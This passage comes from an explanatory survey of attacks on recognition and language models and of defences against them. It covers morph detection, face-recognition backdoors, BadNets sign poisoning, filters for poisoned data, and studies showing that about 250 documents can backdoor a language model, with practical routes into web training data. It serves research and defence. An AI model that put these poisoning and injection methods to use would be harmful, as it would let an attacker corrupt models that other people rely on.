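Morphing is used outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many morphed passports are in use. Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 article in the German magazine Der Spiegel about activists who got a photomontage into a passport, and a 2022 conference talk on cases in Slovenia. They add that the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration procedures. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* mentions a survey at a NIST conference in which ten of 112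 respondents had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six had seen at least 50. People at such a conference are hardly a random sample, and several may have counted the same incidents.

**Single-image detectors** examine only the suspect photo, looking for traces of blending such as odd skin texture or smudged areas around the iris. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that these detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. Most also flagged most printed and scanned photos, genuine or not, which is a problem for countries that accept paper photos by post. According to NIST, by August 2025 the best detected 100% of morphs at the same false positive rate, but only when the morphs came from software whose output they had trained on. On morphs from unfamiliar software,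 detection could fall well below 40%.

**Differential detectors** compare the suspect photo with a trusted one, such as the picture taken at the gate. Their accuracy depends less on which software made the morph. In NIST's tests, the best ones detected 72% to 90% of morphs, depending on the morphing method. In her 2026 talk, Ngan reported that one of the leading detectors caught 72% of morphs, with one false alarm per hundred genuine photos.

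Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a set of gates in a day and one of them carries a morphed passport. That detector would flag about 100 honest travellers and have a 72% chance of flagging the dishonest one. According to Biometric Update, Ngan suggests running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. That would spare honest travellers the delay, but the person with the morph would already have crossed the border.

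In the 2025 guidance, Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator who adds a morph detector to a gate might relax the face matcher slightly, so that the two systems together don't reject too many people. They acknowledge that more impostors could then get through. More morphs would also match, because a morph's similarity score tends to fall between those of genuine pairs and strangers. The operator would therefore have to check that the detector catches more morphs than the looser threshold admits. Another option is to skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos themselves.

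For a flagged traveller, the guidance recommends a second inspection. The officer looks for a scar or mole that appears in only one of the photos, compares the ears, and takes a new high-quality picture. Face-recognition software then compares the passport photo M, the gate photo X and the new photo Y. For an honest traveller, similarity should normally rise in the order

S(M, X) < S(M, Y) < S(X, Y)

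because Y is a better picture than X, and X and Y were taken on the same day. The order alone doesn't clear the traveller. If S(M, Y) is far below the usual score for one person and the passport is fairly new, the photo may be a morph, although injury or surgery can also lower the score. Fingerprints stored in the passport give a more independent check.

A passport office can also search its archive with each new application photo. A morph may match old photos of two different people, with high but slightly reduced scores. The surest defence is to take the photo under supervision and never accept one from the applicant.

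### Glasses as a trigger

Chen and colleagues also used glasses, but they attacked the training data. They added pictures of different people wearing the same pair, all labelled with the target's name, so that the model would learn to associate the glasses with that name. Anyone wearing that pair could then pass as the target, and the glasses could be an ordinary pair from a shop.

Their dataset had about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. With 57 poisoned images, medium-sized glasses added digitally fooled the model about 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model. Other glasses did not work as triggers. The attack also worked when the glasses in the poisoned images were very faint and the team used a normal, visible pair in the attack itself. This took 57 images for purple sunglasses, but up to ten times as many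 for thin black frames.

Real glasses were less reliable. Five friends of the researchers posed at five angles in sunglasses and reading glasses. For two of them, sunglasses worked in every photo after the team had added 40 poisoned images, half of them real photos of the other friends. For the other three, sunglasses still failed in some photos even with 200 poisoned images. With reading glasses and 80 poisoned images, the team reports a success rate of at least 20% for every person, which means only that at least one of each person's five photos worked.

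Fifty-seven poisoned images among 600,000 are easy to overlook, and a filter that discarded the 5% of images farthest from the average removed none of the poisoned images in the attacks the team tested it on. A person who looked through the target's folder would probably notice them. The dataset has about 470 images per name on average, so roughly one in nine of the target's pictures would be poisoned and show other people's faces.

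The attack is also better suited to an office door than to a border, because the model chose from a fixed list of names, as a door system might do with employees. A passport gate compares face embeddings, and the person the attacker wants to impersonate may never have appeared in the training data.

### Removing one direction from the embedding

Zehavi and colleagues attacked face recognition models that compare embeddings. The attacker downloads a finished model, changes its last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. This requires some photos of the chosen people, but no other data or further training. At the checkpoint, the only trigger those people need is their own faces.

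The last layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix W to produce the embedding. To hide one person, the attacker averages the embeddings of that person's photos, scales the average to a unit vector v, and replaces W with

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. The new matrix deletes whatever part of each embedding points along v. For the chosen person, that part is most of what their photos have in common. In the earlier example, two photos of one person were 41 degrees apart. With their shared direction gone, only the unrelated deviations are left, and these are nearly perpendicular. D rises from 0.5 to about 2, so the model treats the photos as showing two strangers.

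Recognition accuracy for everyone else drops very little. A random direction in 512 dimensions has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along v, so the angles between other people's photos barely change.

To make two people match each other, the attacker deletes the difference between their average directions, v₁ − v₂. This moves both averages to their midpoint, but it also spreads the photos out. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, D between two photos of the same person rises from 0.5 to 0.8, much closer to the example's threshold of 1. The attacker corrects this by stretching the embeddings by a factor of about √2 along the shared direction.

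The researchers tested both changes on FaceNet with a standard benchmark of face pairs. Hiding a randomly chosen person succeeded on 97.41% of pairs of that person's photos and lowered the model's overall accuracy from 99.35% to 99.32%. Merging two random people succeeded on 94.82% of pairs and left accuracy at 99.30%. Merging also worked on two people as dissimilar as Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, whom the altered model matched 98.47% of the time. On a benchmark of similar-looking strangers, which requires a stricter threshold, merging succeeded on only 77.48% of pairs.

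Several attackers could alter the same model without knowing about each other. After the researchers hid ten celebrities one after another, each attack still succeeded at least 96.39% of the time, and overall accuracy was 98.87%.

The simplest version of the attack is detectable in the weights. Deleting a direction reduces the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, from 512 to 511, whereas ordinary training almost always produces full rank. But the last layer usually has many more inputs than outputs, so it ignores some combinations of its inputs. The attacker can connect one of these combinations to the output, which restores full rank without bringing back the deleted information.

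A buyer with a trusted copy of the original model could subtract the old matrix from the new one. The difference would have a rank of only one or two for a single hidden person, while ordinary retraining of the whole layer would normally change it in many more directions. An attacker who expected this check could add small random changes throughout the layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a related kind of backdoor can leave almost no statistical trace in the weights of certain networks. However, that backdoor works by adding a secret pattern to the input, which a natural face would not contain.

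### Liveness checks, officers and benchmarks

A liveness check can stop many photos, screens and masks. It does not stop a morph, because the person at the gate is real and the false picture is in the passport. It also gives no grounds for flagging someone wearing ordinary glasses, or someone whose own face triggers a backdoor.

An officer can have a traveller remove their glasses, which defeats both Sharif's printed frames and the glasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger. An officer would also notice if Scarlett Johansson travelled on Morgan Freeman's passport, so an attacker who expected a human check would merge two people who look alike.

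Officers seem to be poor at spotting morphs. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* describes a study in which 572 people, including border guards, document examiners and students, judged whether document photos were genuine or morphed. It calls the results "sobering" and rejects the common assumption that training and experience make guards good at detecting them.

An attack that stops the model from recognizing a person works better against a watchlist camera than at a passport gate. If the camera fails to match the person to the watchlist, it raises no alarm, and officers have no reason to look. At the gate, the person's live photo would not match their own genuine passport, so the gate would refuse them and probably send them to an officer.

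An ordinary accuracy benchmark would reveal none of the backdoors. On 6,000 pairs of faces, the drop from 99.35% to 99.32% is about two extra errors. But the operator of a watchlist has photos of the people an attacker would most want to hide. Comparing several photos of each listed person with one another would expose the attack by Zehavi and colleagues, since nearly all of the hidden person's pairs would fail to match. Comparing every listed person with every other would also reveal merged pairs, but only if both people were on the list, and an accomplice with no record would not be.

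## BadNets, a sign classifier with a hidden trigger

In their 2017 BadNets work, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign model that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small yellow sticker on them that looked like a Post-it note. The researchers could choose what the sticker looked like, whereas Eykholt's team had to compute the pattern on its stickers.

### Relabelled stop signs

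The BadNets researchers started from Faster R-CNN, a standard network that finds objects in a picture and then classifies them. Their dataset had 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To poison it, they copied images of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square near the bottom of each sign and changed the label to "speed limit". The dataset records where each sign is, so they could scale the square to the sign, but they couldn't tilt it to match. They then trained the network on both the originals and the copies. They made two more models in the same way, one with a picture of a bomb as the trigger and the other with a picture of a flower.

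| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues stress that overall accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a model without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell further, by 12 percentage points when the trigger was an image of a bomb. A buyer who tested each class separately, and knew what accuracy to expect from a model without a backdoor, might have become suspicious. But the buyer in the paper's scenario sets a target only for overall accuracy.

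In a second attack, the yellow square made the model give a random wrong answer, and accuracy on signs with the square dropped to 1.3%. The square also lowered accuracy in a model without the backdoor, but only from 90.0% to 82.0%. The team also put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one photograph, which is a much weaker physical test than the drives past Eykholt's stickers.

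The same paper describes a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The researchers trained a separate model for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. On clean digits, each model's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. In another version, the trigger made the model read 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on through all ten digits, and this worked more than 99% of the time.

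The researchers could see part of the backdoor inside these networks. In the digit models, some first-layer filters, which detect small patterns of pixels, responded specifically to the trigger. The sign models had no such filters, but one of their later layers contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

### A model with two weights

A very small model is enough to show why clean accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. Suppose that a classifier computes the score

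s = w·x + v·t

and answers "speed limit" if s is positive and "stop" if it is negative. The number x sums up the sign's normal appearance, and is +1 for a speed limit sign and −1 for a stop sign. The number t is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it isn't. Let w be 2. A clean speed limit sign then scores +2 and a clean stop sign −2, for any value of v. Clean accuracy is 100% whether v is 0, 4 or −1,000. But if v is 4, a stop sign with a sticker scores −2 + 4 = +2, and the classifier reads it as a speed limit.

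A common training rule turns the score into a probability of "speed limit", p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and after each example changes v to

v + t·(y − p)

where y is 1 if the label is "speed limit" and 0 if it is "stop". On a clean example t is 0, so v stays exactly where it was. A million clean examples would not move it.

We now add some poisoned examples, which are stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit" (x = −1, t = 1, y = 1). The weight w stays at 2 and v starts at 0. The first poisoned example has a score of −2 and p = 0.12, so v rises by 0.88. The second raises v to 1.63 and the third to 2.22. A stop sign with a sticker now scores −2 + 2.22, which is positive, so the backdoor works after three examples. After ten, v is 3.97, and a stop sign with a sticker scores almost as high as a real speed limit sign. The training set could also contain 10,000 clean examples, and none of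 them would lower v.

A real network isn't given t, so it needs more examples to learn to detect the sticker from the pixels. The poisoned examples also pull w towards zero, which may explain some of the clean accuracy that the sign models lost. Still, real classifiers nearly as simple as this one do learn triggers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates of 96.67% to 100% for several simple classifiers on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned.

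### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues next tested what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored model for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. Developers often adapt a model by keeping its early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and training new final layers. The researchers did this with clean Swedish images in five classes.

The model adapted from the backdoored American one classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model adapted from an American one without the backdoor. Adding the sticker reduced its accuracy to 61.6%, while the other model's accuracy fell only to 70.2%. The neurons that had responded to the sticker in the backdoored American model still responded to it after the adaptation.

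The two-weight model may explain this. Replacing the final layer gives v a new random value, and clean Swedish signs never correct it because t is 0 for all of them. The sticker therefore pushes the answer in an arbitrary direction. This would lower accuracy without producing the attacker's chosen answer, and the researchers measured only the loss of accuracy here.

They strengthened the attack by multiplying the weights that feed the sticker neurons by a factor k before releasing the American model. With k = 20, accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker was 45.1%, about 25 points lower than for the version without the backdoor. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract therefore refers to the strengthened attack. Clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%, which suggests that the sticker neurons also activate somewhat on clean signs. With k = 100, accuracy was 30.8% with the sticker and 59.4% without,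 and a user might well reject a model that poor.

Retraining has removed other backdoors. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech-recognition models produce a false transcript when a particular person spoke. The attack used two minutes of real recordings of that person, plus synthetic speech in the same voice, and worked on about 90% of new clips for one model and 97% for another. Fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor. This is probably because every recording has a pitch and a timbre, so ordinary speech changes the weights this backdoor uses, whereas ordinary signs barely change the weights that respond to a yellow square. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) found fine-tuning too inconsistent to rely on for image classifiers whose weights they had altered directly.

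### Hiding the trigger and correcting the label

A person inspecting BadNets-style training data can notice an odd patch on a sign and a label that doesn't match the sign. Later attacks hid one or both of these clues.

**Blending** makes the patch faint. The attacker mixes a pattern k into an image x,

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·k

with a small α. With α = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel of value 0.5 under a white part of the pattern becomes 0.55. Chen and colleagues, who used glasses as a trigger for face recognition, blended patterns in this way. Their attacker adds data without knowing anything about the model or the rest of the training set. When the trigger was one particular picture and close variations of it, five poisoned images among about 600,000 were enough. Blending hides the trigger from a person who examines the images, but each image still has the wrong label.

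Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily wrong labels can expose the BadNets attack. They repeated it on CIFAR-10 and found that 75 poisoned images among 50,000 were enough for a working backdoor. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by how well each image fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned. Anyone who checked those 300 would find plainly mislabelled pictures with the same pattern in the corner.

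**Clean-label poisoning** avoids this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This mostly fails on its own. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. The model can already classify these images, so it learns little about the trigger from them. In the two-weight model, the first correctly labelled speed limit sign with a sticker raises v by only 0.12. After ten such signs, v is 0.83 and a stop sign with a sticker still scores −1.17. It would take about 50 such signs to reverse the answer.

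Turner and colleagues solved the problem by making the poisoned images harder to classify. They first altered each image slightly to mislead a separate model, as in an adversarial example, and then added the trigger. The changes were typically about 2% of the range of pixel values, so people still saw a picture that matched its label. If such a change lowers x for a speed limit sign from +1 to −0.5, four of these signs are enough to raise v above 2. In the experiments, poisoning 75 images made the attack succeed more than 50% of the time for half of the classes.

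The team also made the trigger fainter, which raised the number of images needed to about 300. The attacker can still show the full-strength pattern when using the backdoor. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the strong one worked almost every time. Developers routinely crop and mirror training images at random, which stopped a trigger in one corner from working, so the researchers put it in all four.

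Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, are still harder for the attacker, and their success evidently depends a good deal on the set-up. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two such attacks reached only 48.18% and 1.78% success with 10% of the target class poisoned, and therefore uses 50% in its main tests. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got both attacks above 80% on CIFAR-10 with the same 10% share, but neither exceeded 80% on two datasets with more classes.

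**Warping** replaces the added pattern with a slight distortion of the whole image. *WaNet* (2021) bends each picture smoothly, like a print on a gently stretched rubber sheet. Networks are better than people at noticing this distortion. The first networks trained this way learned tiny pixel errors left by the warping program instead of the warp itself, so the finished method adds randomly warped images with correct labels to teach the network that only one particular warp is the trigger. A person who checks the labels can still catch the attack.

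*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) uses **input-dependent triggers**, generating a different faint pattern for each image. This hides the attack from software that looks for one fixed pattern, whether in the training data or by working backwards from the trained model. But the network must still give all these images the same answer, so it has to compute something they have in common. That common feature may be visible inside the network even though the images share no pattern in their pixels.

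### Searching the training data for poison

A developer who suspects poisoning can train a model on the data anyway and see how it represents each example. The representation is the list of numbers that a late layer produces, much like a face embedding. In Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, the program takes all examples with one label, averages their representations to get r̄, and finds the direction u in which they vary most. Each example i, with representation rᵢ, gets the score

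((rᵢ − r̄)·u)²

The program removes the examples with the highest scores, does the same for every other label, and trains a new model on the rest.

The method assumes that poison is the main source of variation in its class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, and its average representation lies a distance Δ from that of the clean examples, the poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ² along the line between the two groups. Suppose that the clean examples have a variance of at most 1 in any direction and that Δ is 10. With 5% poison the added variance is 4.75, so u points almost straight at the poisoned examples. With 0.5% it is only about 0.5, and u may instead follow some innocent difference, such as that between red cars and blue ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

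Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance within either group. For 5% poison this requires a gap of about 11 standard deviations, and for 0.5% about 35.

The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but after retraining the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. The defender has to guess the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it removes 3,750 images across ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where attacks with 1% poison had succeeded every time.

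Activation clustering sorts the representations into groups instead. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reason that the network still detects the features of a stop sign when a sticker makes it answer "speed limit". For each label, they compress the representations to ten numbers and split the examples into two clusters. This always produces two clusters, even if no examples are poisoned, so the defender must decide whether one is poison. A clean class usually divides fairly evenly (the most uneven split in their tests was 70 to 30), while poison tends to form a small cluster of its own. A more reliable check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. If it classifies most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

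In a test on American road signs with a Post-it-like trigger, this method found every poisoned example when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. The researchers did not test it on road signs at 10% or less because they could not get the backdoor to work at those levels. They also removed a backdoor by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing the training. This took 14 passes through those examples, while full retraining took 80 passes through all the data.

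Both methods fail when poisoned and clean examples have similar representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where clustering separates the two poorly. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The attacker reveals the trigger only when using the backdoor. Against this attack, a defender who knew which class was poisoned used spectral signatures to flag 135 of its 800 images, but in most tests none of the 100 poisoned images were among them. Attackers can also add cover images, which contain the trigger but have correct labels. These discourage the network from classifying by the trigger alone, so the poisoned examples stand out less.

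### Filtering in 2026

Yang and colleagues compared their new filter, SCR, with eight older filters on up to twelve attacks and three datasets of small photographs. On each dataset, every older filter missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images from at least one attack. The table compares SCR with the older filter that had the best average.

| Dataset | Best older filter, average share found | Same filter, worst attack | SCR, average share found | SCR, worst attack |
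|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 85.95% | 37.52% | 99.71% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 68.82% | 17.60% | 99.87% | 99.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 87.00% | 0% | 99.81% | 98.67% |

The best older filter on CIFAR-10 is a refinement of spectral signatures, but the researchers helped it by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images.

SCR needs 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the closest matching mixture of trusted images with the same label, then examines the remaining difference. A single odd image is weak evidence, so SCR looks for a class in which many images deviate in the same direction, much more strongly than in other classes. It removes images only from such a class. On average it wrongly flagged less than 2% of clean images, and after retraining, the triggers worked less than 1% of the time.

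Thirty images per class comes to 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and someone has to make sure that none are poisoned. SCR also assumes that the attacker has one target class. The attack that made the classifier read each digit as the next one poisons all ten classes, so probably none would stand out. The comparison also left out the smallest effective attacks. Its lowest poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 was 1%, or 500 images, while Turner's team needed only 75.

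Two filters for text did much worse in tests by Wu and colleagues, whose poisoned data raise a model's benchmark scores. One flags text to which a small language model assigns a low probability. When set to flag 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.80% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the tasks where the trigger was the subject of the text. The other flags examples on which the trained model has a high loss. In two of the three tasks, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so this filter would flag all the clean examples before any poisoned one.

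A defender could reverse that filter, but would need to know whether poisoned examples have higher or lower loss than clean ones. Turner's team found mislabelled images by their high loss because the classifier used to rank them had been trained only on trusted data. A model trained on the poisoned data has already learned the trigger, so its loss on the poisoned examples is low.

All of these filters need the training data, which the buyer of a finished model often can't get. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI excluded the search for poisoned data for this reason and concentrated on inspecting finished models.

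## 250 poisoned documents in a language model's training data

A developer with 50,000 labelled images can filter them and check the ones the filter flags. Language models train on far more data. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, most of it copied from public websites. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to add documents to this data without access to the developer's systems.

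Researchers used to measure such an attack by the share of the data it poisoned. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would need more documents as training sets grew, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

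### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

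A poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would therefore write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity,

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

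where T is the number of tokens in the output and p is the probability of each one. Picking evenly among 100 tokens at every step gives a perplexity of 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size. The table gives the results for the standard amount of training data.

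| Model | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Average gap between poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens | 400 to 500 |

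The smallest model showed the weakest effect, although the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times that of the largest. With 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. With 100, the attack failed at all four sizes. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 ended just before the backdoor would have appeared.

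For a second payload, the team trained Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate test, they gave the same fully poisoned batches to copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary training. All three learned the switch within about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, even though the last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

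### Poison in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of data, often from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

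ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is not a reliable guide to much larger datasets.

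They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch into German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave more than 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The number needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, lowering a setting for the learning rate from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that the amount of poison also matters more than the size of the dataset in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

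### Why clean data dilute the poison so little

Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it rarely contradicts the backdoor, just as clean signs did not change the sticker weight in the two-weight model of BadNets. Training also proceeds in batches, and how far a poisoned document moves the weights depends on its batch and the learning rate. Adding a million clean batches elsewhere does not reduce that movement.

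Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison to learn a backdoor. When they put more poisoned examples in each Pythia batch, the model needed more of them in total, presumably because the same number of examples was then spread over fewer updates. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may partly offset the dilution of the poison in their larger training sets.

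An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The relative rise was approximately

C · ε^a

with values of C and a that depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. In this case the corrupted text affects the same predictions that the clean text is teaching, so more clean text does help.

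Clean training gradually weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave several poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further updates on clean text, and the trigger became less reliable at switching their output to German. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear rule. Llama's backdoor had almost disappeared after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples.

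Because of this forgetting, an attack could eventually need more poisoned documents as the training data grows. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents through 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion tokens apart on average, about 60 times the gap in the largest experiment. Most of one document's effect might fade before the model reached the next. The experiments went up to only 260 billion tokens, so they don't show whether this would happen.

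### When one example is enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in certain simpler models. Earlier proofs either assumed the attacker knew all the training data or required many more poisoned examples.

The proof is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which computes w·x for an input x and chooses the attacker's target class if the result is at least 0. Suppose that training minimises

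½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

where y is +1 for the target class and −1 for the other, and C sets how heavily errors count. At the minimum, w is a weighted sum of the training examples. Any example with y(w·x) below 1 enters this sum with the full weight C.

The attacker adds one example of length r with the label +1, pointing in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything, so the cosine of its angle with each of the n clean examples is probably no larger than some small τ. If the poisoned example scored below 1, it would add C·r² to its own score. The clean examples, each at most R long, could subtract at most C·n·τ·R·r. Its score would then have to be at least 1 after all if

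r² − nτR·r ≥ 1/C

so any r that satisfies this condition forces the model to learn the poisoned example. Now let B be the largest score, positive or negative, that the model gives a normal input. Adding B times the poisoned example to an input raises its score by at least B, from −B at worst to at least 0. The classifier then always chooses the target class.

The attacker needs to know the training method and the values of n, R, C and B, but not any individual training example. For linear regression, the attacker must also query the finished model. The neural network version covers networks built from ReLU layers, a common type, and requires a limit on how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example.

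The poisoned example may have to be far larger than the clean ones. For 10,000 clean examples of length at most 1, with τ = 0.2 and C = 1, its length r has to be just over 2,000, so a program that checked only the size of each example would find it. Much smaller poisoned examples worked in the experiments on real data. If every clean example is zero in some direction, like a pixel that is always black, r only has to reach 1/√C, and the model's answers on clean inputs don't change. Peinemann and colleagues do not analyse whether filters would catch their example.

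The theorem does not cover the transformer networks used for language models. An attacker also can't multiply a document by 2,000, because text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. So the proof doesn't imply that one web page could do what 100 documents failed to do in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Getting text into a training set

In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is access to the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

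Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison a training dataset. The first is to buy expired domains that still supply part of the dataset. Many image datasets are vulnerable to this because they are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. In a simulation, altering 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

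The second route uses pages that anyone can edit. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even if an editor reversed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, which would have lowered it. The researchers made no edits themselves.

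The researchers warned the maintainers of all the datasets, and six datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The most widely used download program can check these hashes and reject altered files, but it also rejects pictures that have only been resized or saved in another format. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include picture hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot so that trusted editors could correct it first. They looked for signs that anybody had already poisoned a dataset through expired domains and found none.

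Hashes don't solve the problem for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages from which many text datasets come, because it has no trusted original for comparison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a randomly chosen page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is

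0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

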